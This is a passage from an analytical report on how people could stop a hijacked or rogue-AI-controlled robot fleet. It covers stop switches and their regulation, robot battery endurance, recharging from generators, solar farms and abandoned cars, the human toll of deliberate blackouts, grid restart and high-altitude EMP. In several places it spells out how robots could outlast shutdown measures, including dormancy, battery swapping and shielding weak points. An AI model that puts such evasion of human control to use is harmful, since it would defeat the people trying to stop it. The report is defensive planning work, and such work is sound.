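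The EU Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230) is due to replace the directive on 20 January 2027. It keeps the duty to fit emergency stops, except on machines where a stop would not reduce the risk and on portable machines held or guided by hand. It goes further than the directive on deliberate interference, requiring control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by outsiders to create a hazard, and manufacturers to protect safety-critical software against both intentional and accidental corruption. Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must also have a supervisory function that lets a person stop it remotely or move it to a safe position. However, the regulation does not cover weapons, aircraft, most road vehicles, or machines built specially for military or police purposes, and these exclusions include the most dangerous machines in the inventory.

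In December 2026, China's government proposed a draft ethics standard that would require humanoid robots to have a "one-click" switch, Stan (2026) reports in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*. The switch would end the robot's emotional mode, in which it simulates feelings and companionship, but would not stop it from moving. The government wants to prevent users from becoming emotionally dependent on robots that work closely with people, for example in home care and childcare.

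China may still be planning rules on stopping humanoids. The ethics draft is one of nine mandatory standards the ministry has planned, and others cover electrical safety, mechanical safety and the management of the whole machine. A requirement for a motion stop would fit naturally into one of those. The public comment period ran only from 3 to 9 December, so the ministry may intend to move quickly.

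### A robot with published weak points

Satyress, a small Californian company, has taken an unusual approach to stopping a robot whose controls have failed. It is developing ThreeHalves, a four-legged robot with a humanlike upper body and a horned head, for forestry work and disaster zones. The robot became widely known in July 2026, partly because the company's website explains how to disable it. Newsweek's report, *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* (2026), describes locks that immobilise the robot if a system fails, and air reservoirs that people can pierce to stop it.

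Air pressure keeps the locks open. If the air escapes, pins lock all the joints, according to The Debrief's *It's Obviously Quite Over the Top*. The robot has an ordinary stop button on its stomach, but pictures on the website suggest that a knife or bullet through an air reservoir would also work. The locks follow the same fail-safe principle as a factory arm's brakes, with air instead of electric current. The design also deals with the falling problem. In a passage quoted in 80 Level's *This robot is supposed to be a rescuer*, Satyress claims that four legs and friction-braked joints make the robot more stable than a two-legged one if it loses motor control.

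A Satyress representative told The Debrief that no software or control system "can be guaranteed to never have any kind of control issue". The company wanted a way to lock the robot's joints remotely without necessarily wrecking the machine. It also uses the robot's shape as a safeguard, since the horns slow it down in standard doorways and larger horns would stop it from getting through.

Nobody can test any of this yet. ThreeHalves is not on sale, and Satyress told The Debrief that it does not work yet and that a commercial version is more than two years away. FOX Weather's *Meet Threehalves* describes a half-built prototype that two people are developing as a side project. The robot is not meant to be autonomous, since a person will operate it by joystick from within sight.

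Published weak points are still relevant to hostile robots, because they could let a bystander stop the machine from several metres away without a password, a network or help from the maker. But they would help mainly against a robot that an outsider has hijacked over a network. An attacker who has the robot in a workshop could use the website to find the reservoirs and cover them with steel plate.

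### Accidents and attacks

Engineers developed emergency stops for accidents. They assumed that the owner wants the machine to be safe, that the machine does not resist, and that someone nearby will notice the danger and press the button. ISO 10218-1, the safety standard for industrial robots, covers intended use and misuse the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, in workplaces that admit only working adults and not the public. It excludes military, police, airborne and consumer robots, service robots in public places, and the hazards that arise when a robot is mounted on a moving platform.

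Each of these assumptions could fail in an attack. People may be unable to get near an armed robot, and other robots could guard it. People planning an attack can order robots without stop buttons or disconnect the buttons beforehand. A humanoid with good enough hands could also reset another robot's stop button, because the intentional human action that ISO 13850 requires is just a twist or a pull on many buttons. After stopping a hostile robot, people should therefore remove its battery or lock its power switch in the off position.

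A rough calculation shows which of these problems matters most. For one class of robot, let *f* be the share with a hardware-level stop, *r* the share of those that people could reach in time, and *w* the share of the stops they reach that actually work. The share of robots still running is then:

Share still running = 1 − *f* × *r* × *w*

If 90% of the humanoids in a fleet have such a stop switch, people reach one robot in ten, and 97% of the switches work, about 91% of the robots keep running. Making every switch work would still leave about 91% running, but reaching half of the robots instead would cut that to about 56%. These inputs are only illustrative, and the share of switches that work could be much lower if the attacker had tampered with them, but more reliable switches still cannot make up for a lack of people close enough to press them.

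*r* varies greatly between the classes in the inventory. It may be close to one for factory arms, since workers are usually nearby and one button can stop a group of machines. In a warehouse, staff could probably stop many robots before leaving the building. *r* is zero for long-range drones in flight and not much higher for armed ground vehicles. Built-in stops are therefore most dependable for the robots that could do the least harm outside their own building.

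Stop switches could help early in an attack that begins by hijacking civilian robots, because staff are often close by and the switches would be intact unless the attacker had found a way to disable them remotely. Each robot that staff stop in the first minutes leaves one fewer for others to outlast or destroy later. Most of this advantage is gone once the attacker has gathered the robots and driven people away.

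There is less evidence on how stop switches perform under attack than on how they perform in accidents. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (József Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025 and found that most concentrate on physical safety, while fewer address cybersecurity or standards. A good accident record does not prove that a stop switch would withstand an intelligent opponent.

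### Whether hardware stops should be mandatory

Hardware-level stops are still worth having. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* argues for making a robot's safety independent of its AI model's decisions, with zones around people that its arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake for when the AI fails. It also gives a reason not to leave this to manufacturers. Until regulators settle who is liable for harm done by such robots, market pressure will favour rapid deployment over careful engineering.

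Some companies are instead moving towards closer integration of the safety system with the robot's main controls. Nvidia has announced a safety system for humanoids that interprets sensor data and stops the robot when conditions become unsafe. Amit Goel, one of its directors, told Mint that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to communicate often. Such a system could prevent many accidents that a simple button cannot, because it can react before anyone notices the danger. But an attacker who has compromised one of these "brains" might use any connection between them to reach the other. A robot could have both the integrated system and a simple power cutoff as a backup.

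The objections to mandatory stop switches depend on who can use the switches. A button on the robot's body lets thieves and vandals halt it, which is a nuisance for a delivery company and a more serious problem for a security firm or a patient who relies on a care robot. These drawbacks seem minor for most civilian robots, and a person has to be next to a robot to press its button.

A compulsory remote stop that reached every robot in a country would be one of the most valuable targets for any attacker, who could use it to halt hospital and farm robots, or the machines people were using to defend themselves. Governments already have related concerns about networked robots. When the Trump administration announced restrictions on new Chinese-made humanoid and four-legged robots in July 2026, federal officials warned that foreign adversaries could use such systems for surveillance or interfere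 with them remotely, according to Newsweek.

Remote stop switches also raise a civil-rights objection. A government could use one to disable a journalist's drone or a political opponent's robots without entering anyone's property. If the heartbeat signal passed through a central server, the server could also record when each robot was in use and perhaps where, which for a care robot means a record of its owner's daily life. Courts could require a warrant for each stop, but there might be no time to get one during an attack. And if the government itself were the attacker, it could leave its own robots running and switch off everyone else's. If the permission signal were split between independent bodies, any one of them could still stop the robots by withholding its part. Requiring several bodies to agree to a stop order would help prevent such abuse, but it would also make the switch slower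 to use in an attack.

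## Calculating how long robots run without outside power

After a power cut, a mobile robot's energy endurance depends on how much energy it carries and how quickly it uses it:

Running time = usable stored energy / average power

A humanoid that stores 2 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and draws an average of 500 watts (W) runs for 2,000 / 500 = 4 hours. The formula counts only usable energy because a lithium battery's protective electronics disconnect it before the cells are completely empty. If the humanoid could use only 90% of its 2 kWh, it would stop 24 minutes earlier. The average power includes what everything on board uses, including the sensors and computers, both while the robot stands and while it walks.

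A humanoid uses energy to stay upright even when it is idle. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) notes that wheeled robots do not, and identifies the motors and graphics processors as a humanoid's largest energy consumers. In *Stay Seated*, Yanagida, Miyazawa and Horii (2026) found that an idle Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid, drew 111 W from its battery while standing and 101 W while sitting on a chair. At those rates, its 421 watt-hour (Wh) battery would last about 3.8 hours standing and 4.2 hours seated. These estimates are rough because they rest on one 60-second trial in each posture and assume that the robot could use the whole battery.

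### Replacing the example with published figures

The example of 2 kWh and 500 W is close to what the American company Figure states for its current humanoid, the Figure 03. Its *F.03 Battery Development* gives the robot a 2.3 kWh battery and five hours of running time, an average of 460 W. Unitree says its H2 Plus, a 70 kg humanoid, has a 0.972 kWh battery and runs for about three hours, an average of 324 W. Two Tesla engineers said in an interview reported in 凤凰网's *特斯拉Optimus上岗，为CyberCab无人车充电* (2026) that Optimus has a battery of about 2.5 kWh, which would last about five hours at 500 W.

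Dividing a maker's stated battery capacity by the stated running time gives the average power, but this can't verify the running time, because both numbers come from the maker. Figure says its robot runs for five hours "at peak performance" but does not define the phrase. A robot that carried heavy loads upstairs the whole time might stop much sooner. To estimate cautiously how long people would have to hold out, a classifier should use the longest credible running time and should not assume that robots will stop on schedule.

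Robots will also have different amounts of charge when the power fails. If charge levels in a fleet are spread evenly between empty and full, and a full battery lasts four hours, half the robots will have stopped after two hours and all of them after four. An attacker who chooses when to attack can charge every robot beforehand, and nearly all of them would then run for the full four hours.

### Load, speed, software and cold

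Carrying things shortens the running time. The As2 Pro, an 18 kg four-legged robot, walks for about four hours unloaded and more than two and a half hours with 13 kg on its back, according to laboratory figures from Unitree. The company's larger B2 loses less, with claimed times of more than five hours unloaded and more than four with 20 kg. The Robot Report writes that Unitree's A2 can walk for three hours with 25 kg. Equipment that draws electricity from the robot also shortens the running time. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Specifications* lists about 90 minutes for the four-legged Spot on its 564 Wh battery, or about 60 minutes if it also powers its payloads.

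Walking faster usually takes more power, but it can get a robot further on one charge. X2-N is an experimental humanoid that can walk or roll on wheels built into its legs. In the tests in *X2-N* (2026), it drew 133 W walking at 0.4 metres per second and 173 W walking at 1 metre per second. The faster walk would empty the battery in 23% less time, but the robot would cover nearly twice the distance. Rolling at 1 metre per second took only 111 W. An attacker would presumably have robots move fast when pursuing people and rest when guarding a gate, so the same robot could run for much longer in some parts of an attack than in others.

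A robot's walking software can affect its power use more than its speed does. *Feedback-Modulated Harmonic Policies for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) reports battery measurements from a Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot, under two walking programs. One drew 459 W at 0.86 metres per second, and the other drew 249 W at 0.92 metres per second. The same battery would therefore have lasted 84% longer with the second program. The measurements covered only a few seconds at a time on a flat indoor floor, and the first program may simply have been a poor one. Still, anyone who can update a fleet's software might be able to extend its endurance after a classifier has recorded it.

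Cold reduces the energy that a lithium battery can deliver, often by 20% to 40% at −20 °C, although a working robot recovers part of the loss by warming its own battery. A 30% reduction would cut a five-hour runtime to three and a half hours. Boston Dynamics' *Atlas* rates the company's humanoid for temperatures from −20 to 40 °C but gives only one battery life, four hours, which is unlikely to hold across the whole range. Charging a lithium battery below freezing can also damage it. Heat slows charging as well. Spot's dock takes about 50 minutes to charge the battery to 80% at 25 °C, but about two and a half hours at 35 °C.

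### Endurance by class of robot

The table includes manufacturers' claims, which are usually for a new battery in mild conditions. Battery ageing will shorten the times. The drone, vehicle and aircraft figures come from widely published specifications and rough calculations.

| Class | Example | Energy on board | Endurance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Figure 03 | 2.3 kWh | 5 hours | Claim by Figure |
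| Humanoid | Atlas | Battery | 4 hours | Claim by Boston Dynamics |
| Humanoid | Unitree H2 Plus | 0.972 kWh | About 3 hours | Claim by Unitree |
| Humanoid | Unitree G1 | 0.421 kWh | 3.8 hours standing | Power measured by Yanagida and colleagues, then extrapolated |
| Four-legged | Spot | 0.564 kWh | 1.5 hours; 1 hour when powering payloads | Claim by Boston Dynamics |
| Four-legged | Unitree As2 Pro | Battery | About 4 hours; over 2.5 hours with 13 kg | Laboratory figures from Unitree |
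| Four-legged | Unitree B2 | Battery | Over 5 hours; over 4 hours with 20 kg | Claim by Unitree |
| Small drone | DJI Mavic 3 camera drone | 0.077 kWh | Up to 46 minutes | Maker's claim, in still air |
| Small drone | Battery-powered attack drone | Battery | Roughly 10 to 30 minutes | Typical estimate |
| Long-range drone | Shahed-136 attack drone | Petrol | About 6 to 14 hours | Estimated range divided by speed |
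| Long-range drone | MQ-9 Reaper | Liquid fuel | Up to 27 hours | Maker's claim |
| Ground vehicle | Electric car | 75 kWh | Just under 4 hours at 100 km/h | Calculation, assuming 20 kW |
| Ground vehicle | THeMIS tracked military robot | Diesel and battery | Up to 15 hours; about 1.5 hours on battery alone | Maker's claim |
| Solar aircraft | Zephyr | Sunlight and battery | 67 days | Actual flight in 2025 |

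Small drones stop soonest because hovering takes a lot of power for their weight. But their batteries hold so little energy that an ordinary car battery could recharge one several times.

Zephyr, a solar-powered aircraft, can stay in the air for months by charging its batteries during the day and flying on them at night. It has to be extremely light to do this, so it carries only a few kilograms of equipment, enough for a camera or a radio relay but not for a useful load of bombs. In an attack, such aircraft would be useful mainly for watching people and relaying messages between other robots.

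### Swapping batteries

A robot with a spare battery does not need to wait for its battery to recharge. Walker S2, a factory humanoid from the Chinese company UBTECH, runs for about two hours walking or four standing, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025). When a battery runs low, the robot walks to a charging pod, takes out the used battery, leaves it in a slot to charge and fits a full one. UBTECH claims the swap takes no more than three minutes. Atlas can also change its own batteries in under three minutes, according to The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for warehouses and factory floors*.

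These robots no longer need a person to keep them supplied, but they do need charged batteries. If nothing recharges the used ones, the calculation becomes:

Running time with spares = running time per battery × (1 + charged spares per robot)

A hundred humanoids that run for five hours on one battery and share 300 charged spares could work for 20 hours after a power cut. They would still stop once the spares ran out. The inventory should list spare batteries as well as the robots, because a warehouse full of spares could keep the robots running for days instead of overnight.

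Walker S2's design also complicates the advice to remove a stopped robot's battery. The robot has two batteries, and the second keeps it powered while the first is swapped. Someone who removed only one might leave the robot able to move.

Fast charging can achieve much the same as swapping batteries. Agility Robotics claims that its Digit 5 humanoid, due to reach its first customers in the first half of 2027, will work for 90 minutes after nine minutes on a charger, according to Fakti.bg's *The Digit 5 humanoid robot can work for more than 20 hours*. The charger must therefore supply at least ten times the robot's average power, so a robot that averages 500 W needs a charger of at least 5 kW. One charger could keep eleven robots running by charging them in turn.

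An attacker could therefore use short gaps in a blackout to recharge its robots. If a government restored electricity for one hour a day to run water pumps and hospitals, each connected charger could refill six robots in that hour. Figure's robot charges more slowly, at 2 kW, and would need at least 69 minutes for its 2.3 kWh. In either case, people would have to disconnect the charging sites from the restored supply to keep the robots from using it.

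Robots may also learn to recharge other kinds of machine. The Tesla engineers said that Optimus was learning to plug in the company's driverless taxis and might later do maintenance on them. A taxi fleet normally depends on depot staff to connect the charging cables. Once humanoids can do that job, the taxis can be recharged even if the staff are driven away.

### Fuel, generators and solar panels

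Fuel holds far more energy than a battery of the same weight. Spot's 5.2 kg battery stores about 0.11 kWh per kilogram. Petrol contains about 12 kWh per kilogram, and if a small generator turns a fifth of that into electricity, each kilogram yields 2.4 kWh, 22 times as much as the battery. One litre of petrol would give about 1.8 kWh in that generator, enough to run a humanoid averaging 460 W for almost four hours before charging losses. A robot could carry a full 20-litre can back to its base and run on it for three days.

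Larger diesel generators are more efficient. A 1 megawatt (MW) set, the size a big hospital might have for emergencies, burns roughly 6,000 litres a day and could support 2,000 humanoids at 500 W each. A road tanker with 30,000 litres would run it for about five days. After that, the fleet depends on fuel deliveries, which people can stop by blocking roads, draining depots or setting tanks on fire. But an attacker that had filled its tanks in advance might not need a delivery for weeks.

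A city without mains power still contains a lot of stored electricity, some of it in electric cars abandoned by people who fled. Some of these cars have sockets that supply household appliances, and one with a full 75 kWh battery could run a humanoid for nearly a week. The robots would need suitable cables and chargers, and many of the cars would be locked or only partly charged. But if robots could use even a small share of them, an estimate of running time based only on the robots' own batteries could be too low.

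Solar panels provide less power but do not run out. A typical 400 W panel covers about two square metres. If it averages 15% of its rated output over day and night, it produces 1.4 kWh a day, enough for a humanoid to work for about three hours. Keeping one humanoid at work around the clock would take about eight panels and energy storage for the night. The robot could hardly wear that many panels, and one of 0.15 square metres, about the area of its back, would average perhaps 5 W, around 1% of what it needs. Solar power therefore suits a fleet that returns to a base, which gives people a fixed target.

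### Why a robot that has stopped may not be disabled

A motionless robot may have an empty battery, or it may be saving its remaining charge. People who walk up to it can't easily tell which.

Switching off the motors only doubles Spot's battery life, from 90 minutes to three hours, because its computers and sensors still draw about 188 W. A robot could wait much longer if it switched off almost everything except a clock or a simple radio receiver. If that drew 0.1 W and the battery lost another 2% of its full charge each month through self-discharge, a humanoid with a 2.3 kWh battery would still have about half its charge after ten months, enough for roughly two and a half hours of work.

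A humanoid could also stay dormant and wake for ten minutes a day. Ten minutes of activity at 460 W uses about 77 Wh, so it could last about four weeks on a single charge. Its total working time would be less than five hours, but ten minutes may be enough to attack a repair crew or block a substation door. A robot that moves unpredictably for a month could be a bigger problem for people nearby than one that runs for five hours and stops.

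Other machines can extend their running time even more by staying still. A driverless car whose computers and sensors draw 1 kW could sit at the roadside for three days with everything switched on, and for months with nearly everything off. In the war in Ukraine, soldiers have landed small drones beside roads and left them there until a vehicle came past. A drone like the Mavic 3, which can hover for only about 40 minutes, could watch from the ground for about a day if its camera and radio drew 3 W.

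An empty battery is also only a temporary obstacle. Another robot could bring a charged one, or the robot could start again when mains power returned to the charger it was standing on. A classifier who has set a one-year deadline for stopping the robots should count one that ran flat in the first week as stopped only if people have removed all its batteries, broken a part it cannot move without, or made sure that nothing will recharge it before the deadline.

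If 10,000 humanoids run out of power across a city and two people need half an hour to find and disable each one, the job takes 10,000 person-hours, or 1,250 eight-hour working days. A hundred people could do it in two weeks. They would have to finish before the power came back, and some of the robots they approached might still be dangerous.

### From one robot to a fleet

Once robots can recharge, battery capacity no longer determines how long the attack lasts. The limit is the amount of power that the attacker still controls:

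Number sustained = average local power / average power per robot

A solar farm rated at 10 MW reaches that output only in strong sunshine. Its capacity factor is its average output over the year as a share of its rating. At a capacity factor of 20%, the farm averages 2 MW, enough to run 4,000 robots at 500 W each. If charging and conversion lose 15% of the energy, it can run 3,400.

These robots could not all work through the night without extra storage. Four thousand humanoids with 2 kWh batteries can store 8 megawatt-hours (MWh), but they would use 28 MWh in a 14-hour night. The attacker could add large stationary batteries, keep spare batteries for the robots or stop the robots after dark. The farm's daily output of 48 MWh is enough for 96,000 robot-hours before losses, such as 4,000 robots working around the clock or 8,000 working 12 hours a day.

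The result depends heavily on location and season. In Britain, the yearly capacity factor of solar farms is closer to 10%, and in December it can fall to about 3%. At 3%, the same 10 MW farm would support only 600 robots, before losses. An attack that a solar farm could sustain in July might shrink by itself in winter, though the robots left without power could go dormant until spring.

Most solar farms would also shut down in a blackout. Their inverters, which turn the panels' direct current into alternating current, usually synchronize with the grid and switch off when it fails, partly to protect repair workers. To run a farm without the grid, an attacker would need inverters that can set the voltage and frequency themselves, normally with a large battery attached. This equipment is on the market, but few farms have it. The classifier should therefore check whether a site can start and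 run without the grid, because its rated output alone doesn't show this.

Needing to return to a base to charge also limits where robots can go. A humanoid that walks at 5 km/h and runs for four hours can travel 20 km, so it has to turn back after 10 km. Robots based at one solar farm could dominate a circle 20 km across, but they could not occupy a country. To reach further, they would need vehicles or more bases, or they would have to abandon robots where they stopped. People could use the robots' range to work out which areas were safe and which base to attack. A 10 MW solar farm covers about 15 hectares and is impossible to hide from a satellite, and its transformers are slow to replace.

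A national blackout would matter more to a large fleet than to a small one. The 100,000 humanoids that China expected its makers to produce in 2026 would need 50 megawatts if they all worked continuously, which one modest gas-fired power station could supply. The billion humanoids that Morgan Stanley projects for 2050 would need 500 gigawatts, about as much as the United States uses on average today. A fleet that size would need much of the world's electricity system rather than a few solar farms and captured generators, so people who could hold or wreck that system would have far more influence over the fleet than they would over a small one.

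### What a power cut can achieve

Suppose an attacker has 10,000 humanoids that each hold 2 kWh and draw 500 W. If people cut the mains everywhere and the attacker has no other power source, each robot has enough energy for four hours of work, which it can spread over a longer period by working in short bursts. If the attacker also holds the 10 MW solar farm and can run it without the grid, there is enough energy to keep 3,400 robots working indefinitely, while the other 6,600 wait nearby and take turns. The power cut would then reduce the number of robots working at once by about two-thirds, which could save many lives, but the robots would still control the area around the farm.

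A power cut quickly limits battery-powered robots that have no charging site of their own. It does little against fuel-powered robots until they use up their stocks, or against a fleet with even modest generating capacity of its own. People have to find and disconnect the sites that power such a fleet, and a nationwide blackout may add little to that.

The estimate of P(stopped) should reflect how well the attacker can power the robots without the grid. A power cut might justify a high value if a hijacker has seized delivery robots scattered across a city and has no base and no way to restart a generator. If the attacker has spent a year buying solar panels, inverters and fuel, the same cut justifies only a small increase. The inventory should therefore list, for each charging site, the average power available without the grid, the days of stored fuel, and the number of charged spare batteries.

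## Weighing what a blackout costs people against what it costs robots

A power cut stops robots from recharging, but it also stops the pumps, hospitals and telephones that people depend on. The harm to each side depends on how much of the grid people switch off, how long they leave it off and who has reserves.

### From one charging site to a whole grid

| What loses power | Who can normally order the cut | Who else loses power |
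|---|---|---|
| One charging site | The site's owner, or the company that runs the local power lines | Usually the rest of the building, sometimes the street |
| One data centre | Its operator, or the company that supplies it | Everyone who uses its computing, possibly including hospitals and banks |
| A region | The local or national grid operator, often on a government's instructions | Hundreds of thousands to millions of people |
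| A whole grid | The national grid operator, in practice with the government's backing | Everyone without a supply of their own |

The law differs between countries, and governments generally wrote their emergency plans for electricity shortages. Britain's plan lets network companies disconnect areas in turn for three hours at a time, while major hospitals and some other sites keep their supply. Network companies could use the same switching against robots, as long as crews can open the switches by hand if the attacker controls the software. If the government itself leads the attack, cutting the power would depend on sabotage or on engineers who disobey the government.

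A data centre is often an easier target than the robots it controls. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts (MW) uses as much electricity as 200,000 humanoids averaging 500 watts each, which is twice as many as China expected its manufacturers to build in 2026. If a hundred robots shared each charging site, people would have to find and disconnect 2,000 sites, whereas a data centre usually has only a few connections to the grid. Cutting those connections may disable the controlling computers long before people could reach all the robots. It would not stop robots that can operate on their own, and another data centre might take over the work.

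The computers will probably also have generators. These burn about 6,000 litres of diesel a day for each megawatt, so a 100 MW site would need 600,000 litres a day, or 20 road tankers. Data centres commonly store enough for one to three days. After that they would depend on deliveries, which people could stop. Some large sites generate their own power from gas, so people would have to close the pipeline too.

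Disconnecting a very large user can also disturb the rest of the grid. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia made about 60 data centres switch to their own backup power. The grid suddenly lost 1,500 MW of demand, and operators had to reduce generation to keep it stable. A planned disconnection in stages would be safer but would give the attacker more warning.

### The first day without power

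On 28 April 2025 at 12:33, the mainland grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed, though nobody had attacked them. Voltage rose quickly and power stations disconnected one after another, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary of the official investigation by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Pacheco (2025) reports in *Obsolete electricity grid triggered blackout in Portugal and Spain, experts reveal* that 60 million people were affected. That is roughly the whole population of the two countries, including islands that kept their power. About 55 million people live on the mainland.

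*Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery* (Beck Peccoz, 2025) reports that trains, lifts, traffic lights and card payments stopped at once. Mobile data typically lasted about two hours and calls about four, until the batteries at the masts ran down. In Portugal, the share of users with no service at all rose from under 0.1% to over 10% within two hours and to more than a third by the evening, according to *From Vulnerability to Resilience* (Kehoe, 2025).

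Fuel soon became hard to get because most filling stations need electricity to pump it. Tankers that still had fuel got stuck in traffic, and Beck Peccoz reports that some generators ran dry. Staff at a small data centre in Madrid kept their only generator running with fuel from their own cars, and had 20 minutes' worth left when the power returned.

During the blackout in Spain, hospitals had generators, but patients at home often had no backup power. Castro-Delgado, Azeli and colleagues found in *Blackout in Spain* (2025) that none of the country's emergency medical services had a blackout plan and that some emergency calls could not connect. Home oxygen machines typically have no battery, and portable ones last two to eight hours. At least one person died because a home ventilator failed.

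Accounts differ on whether the water supply kept running. Beck Peccoz lists it among the services that did, but Bluefield Research's *Spain's Blackouts Strain Water Utilities* (2025) describes interruptions and low pressure in urban and rural areas, depending on the backup power available. Water companies need electric pumps to raise, treat and distribute water, and InSpain.news' *How a power blackout can affect Spain's water supply* estimates that backup generators can keep the pumps going for a few hours or days at most. Food in a closed refrigerator stays safe for about four hours, and food in a full freezer stays frozen for about two days.

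Officials attributed eight deaths to the blackout, but statistics suggest a higher toll. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) uses deaths from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would have died without the blackout. It estimates 167 extra deaths in Spain (95% interval 28 to 300) on the day of the blackout and the next two days, and finds no clear increase in Portugal. Over the whole week, it finds no clear increase in Spain either, perhaps because some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) estimates 147 extra deaths over three days, but its interval includes zero.

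The weather was mild and the power was off for only about ten hours. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite research linking the August 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States to a 25% rise in non-accidental deaths. A society can survive a one-day power cut, but anyone who orders one should expect deaths and choose mild weather if possible.

### Weeks and months

Hurricane Maria destroyed Puerto Rico's electricity grid in September 2017. According to *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure*, more than 200 days passed before most residents had power again. After a month, only 9 of 68 hospitals had their electricity back, and about half of the residents had lost water and sanitation services. Households went without electricity for 84 days on average, according to *Energy, Poverty, and Health in Climate Change*.

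The first official count of deaths from Hurricane Maria in Puerto Rico was 64. A later study for the Puerto Rican government raised it to 2,975, according to *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*. A review of the estimates suggests 3,000 to 3,500, and another widely quoted estimate is 4,645. Puerto Rico had about 3.3 million people, so 2,975 deaths is roughly 900 per million, compared with about four per million in mainland Spain. The comparison is rough because the storm also flooded homes and blocked roads, so the lack of electricity caused only some of the deaths.

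If a worldwide blackout killed people at Puerto Rico's rate, it would kill about seven million. The true number could be far higher, because Puerto Rico received generators and medical supplies from the mainland United States, and in a worldwide blackout no place with power would be left to send help. Some American campaigners have claimed that up to 90% of the US population would die in a year without electricity. That figure is based on little more than an exchange at a 2008 congressional hearing, but nobody has measured what happens when a whole continent loses power for months.

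### People may lose contact before the machines do

A general blackout can disconnect the defenders while leaving the attacker's computers online. Hohlfeld's *When the Lights Went Out* measured traffic at four large internet exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another, on the day of the Iberian blackout. Traffic fell by 33% to 70% within minutes because millions of people could no longer get online. It never fell to zero because the routers and data centres had batteries and generators. Hours later, the diesel generators at one major data centre began to fail, which disturbed global internet routing more than the blackout had.

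Generators can also replace the grid for years if fuel keeps arriving. In Lebanon, where power cuts are chronic, most internet infrastructure runs mainly on generators, according to the Internet Society. An attacker with secure fuel supplies might keep a data centre running long after people in the surrounding city had lost the use of their phones.

### Black start

Whoever switches off a whole grid has to be able to restart it. Most power stations need electricity for their own pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. A "black start" therefore begins at the few stations that can start without power from the grid, often hydroelectric plants that need only a battery or a small diesel generator to open their gates. Engineers use such a station to energise a power line, then connect other stations and small groups of customers, keeping supply and demand equal at every step. They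 build several of these small working grids, called "islands", then match the timing of their alternating current and join them.

Restarting a grid is much easier when a neighbouring grid still works. Ten minutes after the Iberian collapse, Spain had power at its first substation through a line from France, according to Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator. Spain also used black starts, in which power stations restart without outside electricity, and had eight separately powered "islands" by 15:30, according to Power Peak Digest. Portugal had to begin alone, and its two black-start stations failed at first. They succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26, according to ENTSO-E's chronology (2025), and a line from Spain helped from 18:36. Portugal's main grid was complete at 00:22 and Spain's at about 04:00, roughly 12 and 16 hours after the collapse. By 07:00, Red Eléctrica had restored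 99.95% of demand.

A deliberate blackout across all of Europe would leave no working neighbouring grid to help. If it lasted, the batteries that run the switches and controls in substations would also run out, often within a day or so. Crews would then have to bring generators to each site, possibly past hostile robots. Digital Substation reports that the official investigation recommends testing black starts every three years. A classifier should put little trust in an untested restart plan.

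### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear warhead exploding high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can create damaging voltages in wires and electronics over a wide area. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, examines whether the United States could use such pulses against an AI system that had spread around the world.

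The first part of the pulse lasts a tiny fraction of a second and does most of the damage to electronics. Its field peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, which could induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre wire, enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal walls weakens the field tenfold, and large data centres may offer good shielding. Vermeer thinks the actual damage is practically impossible to know without setting off a pulse. A slower part of the pulse could wreck the transmission grid, so the attack might damage people's electricity supply more reliably than it damaged the computers.

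One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field exceeds 75% of its peak over only about 100,000. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The atmosphere would need time to recover between detonations, and nobody knows how long.

Other nuclear powers could mistake the launches for a first strike and retaliate. Even if they didn't, Vermeer argues, the pulse makes sense only if it harms the AI's ability to achieve its aims more than humanity's efforts to survive. He warns that shielded robots might be largely unaffected and that the AI might restore itself from backups, while people would have lost the computers, telephones and electricity they needed to fight it.

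Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the necessary conditions would hold. When people know which computers to target, he thinks it is better to cut power to a group of data centres or a region. His paper doesn't analyse these local cuts in detail because it focuses on methods that could work worldwide.

### Who can hold out longer

Vermeer's condition implies that a power cut helps only if people can endure it longer than the robots can. Almost any town can outlast a humanoid that runs for five hours and has no spare battery or charging site. But a fleet with two weeks of diesel will probably outlast the town's water supply, so people should attack the fuel and keep their own electricity on.

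The power cut also has to last until people have disabled the stopped robots. Suppose 10,000 hijacked humanoids keep running for five hours after it starts, and a thousand people then take ten hours to disable them. If the grid takes another 16 hours to restart, some homes will be without power for 31 hours. That is bearable if hospitals and waterworks have three days of fuel, but not if they have only one day's worth.

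"Endure" cannot mean that nobody dies. For the recovery test, a cut is worth making if it lowers P(existential). Suppose that the chance of no recovery is 50% if people fail to stop the robots and 1% if they succeed, and that they have a 60% chance of success without a blackout:

P(existential) = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 20.6%

A blackout raises the chance of success to 70%, but it also damages society, so that the chance of no recovery after success rises to 5%:

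P(existential) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 18.5%

The blackout helps a little. If it did enough damage to raise that 5% above 8%, it would make an existential catastrophe more likely. These inputs are invented, but they show how easily the harm to survivors can cancel a real military gain. The same method can compare a general blackout with cutting power to one data centre, which might stop fewer robots but would do far less damage.

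### Stocks, hand controls and local grids

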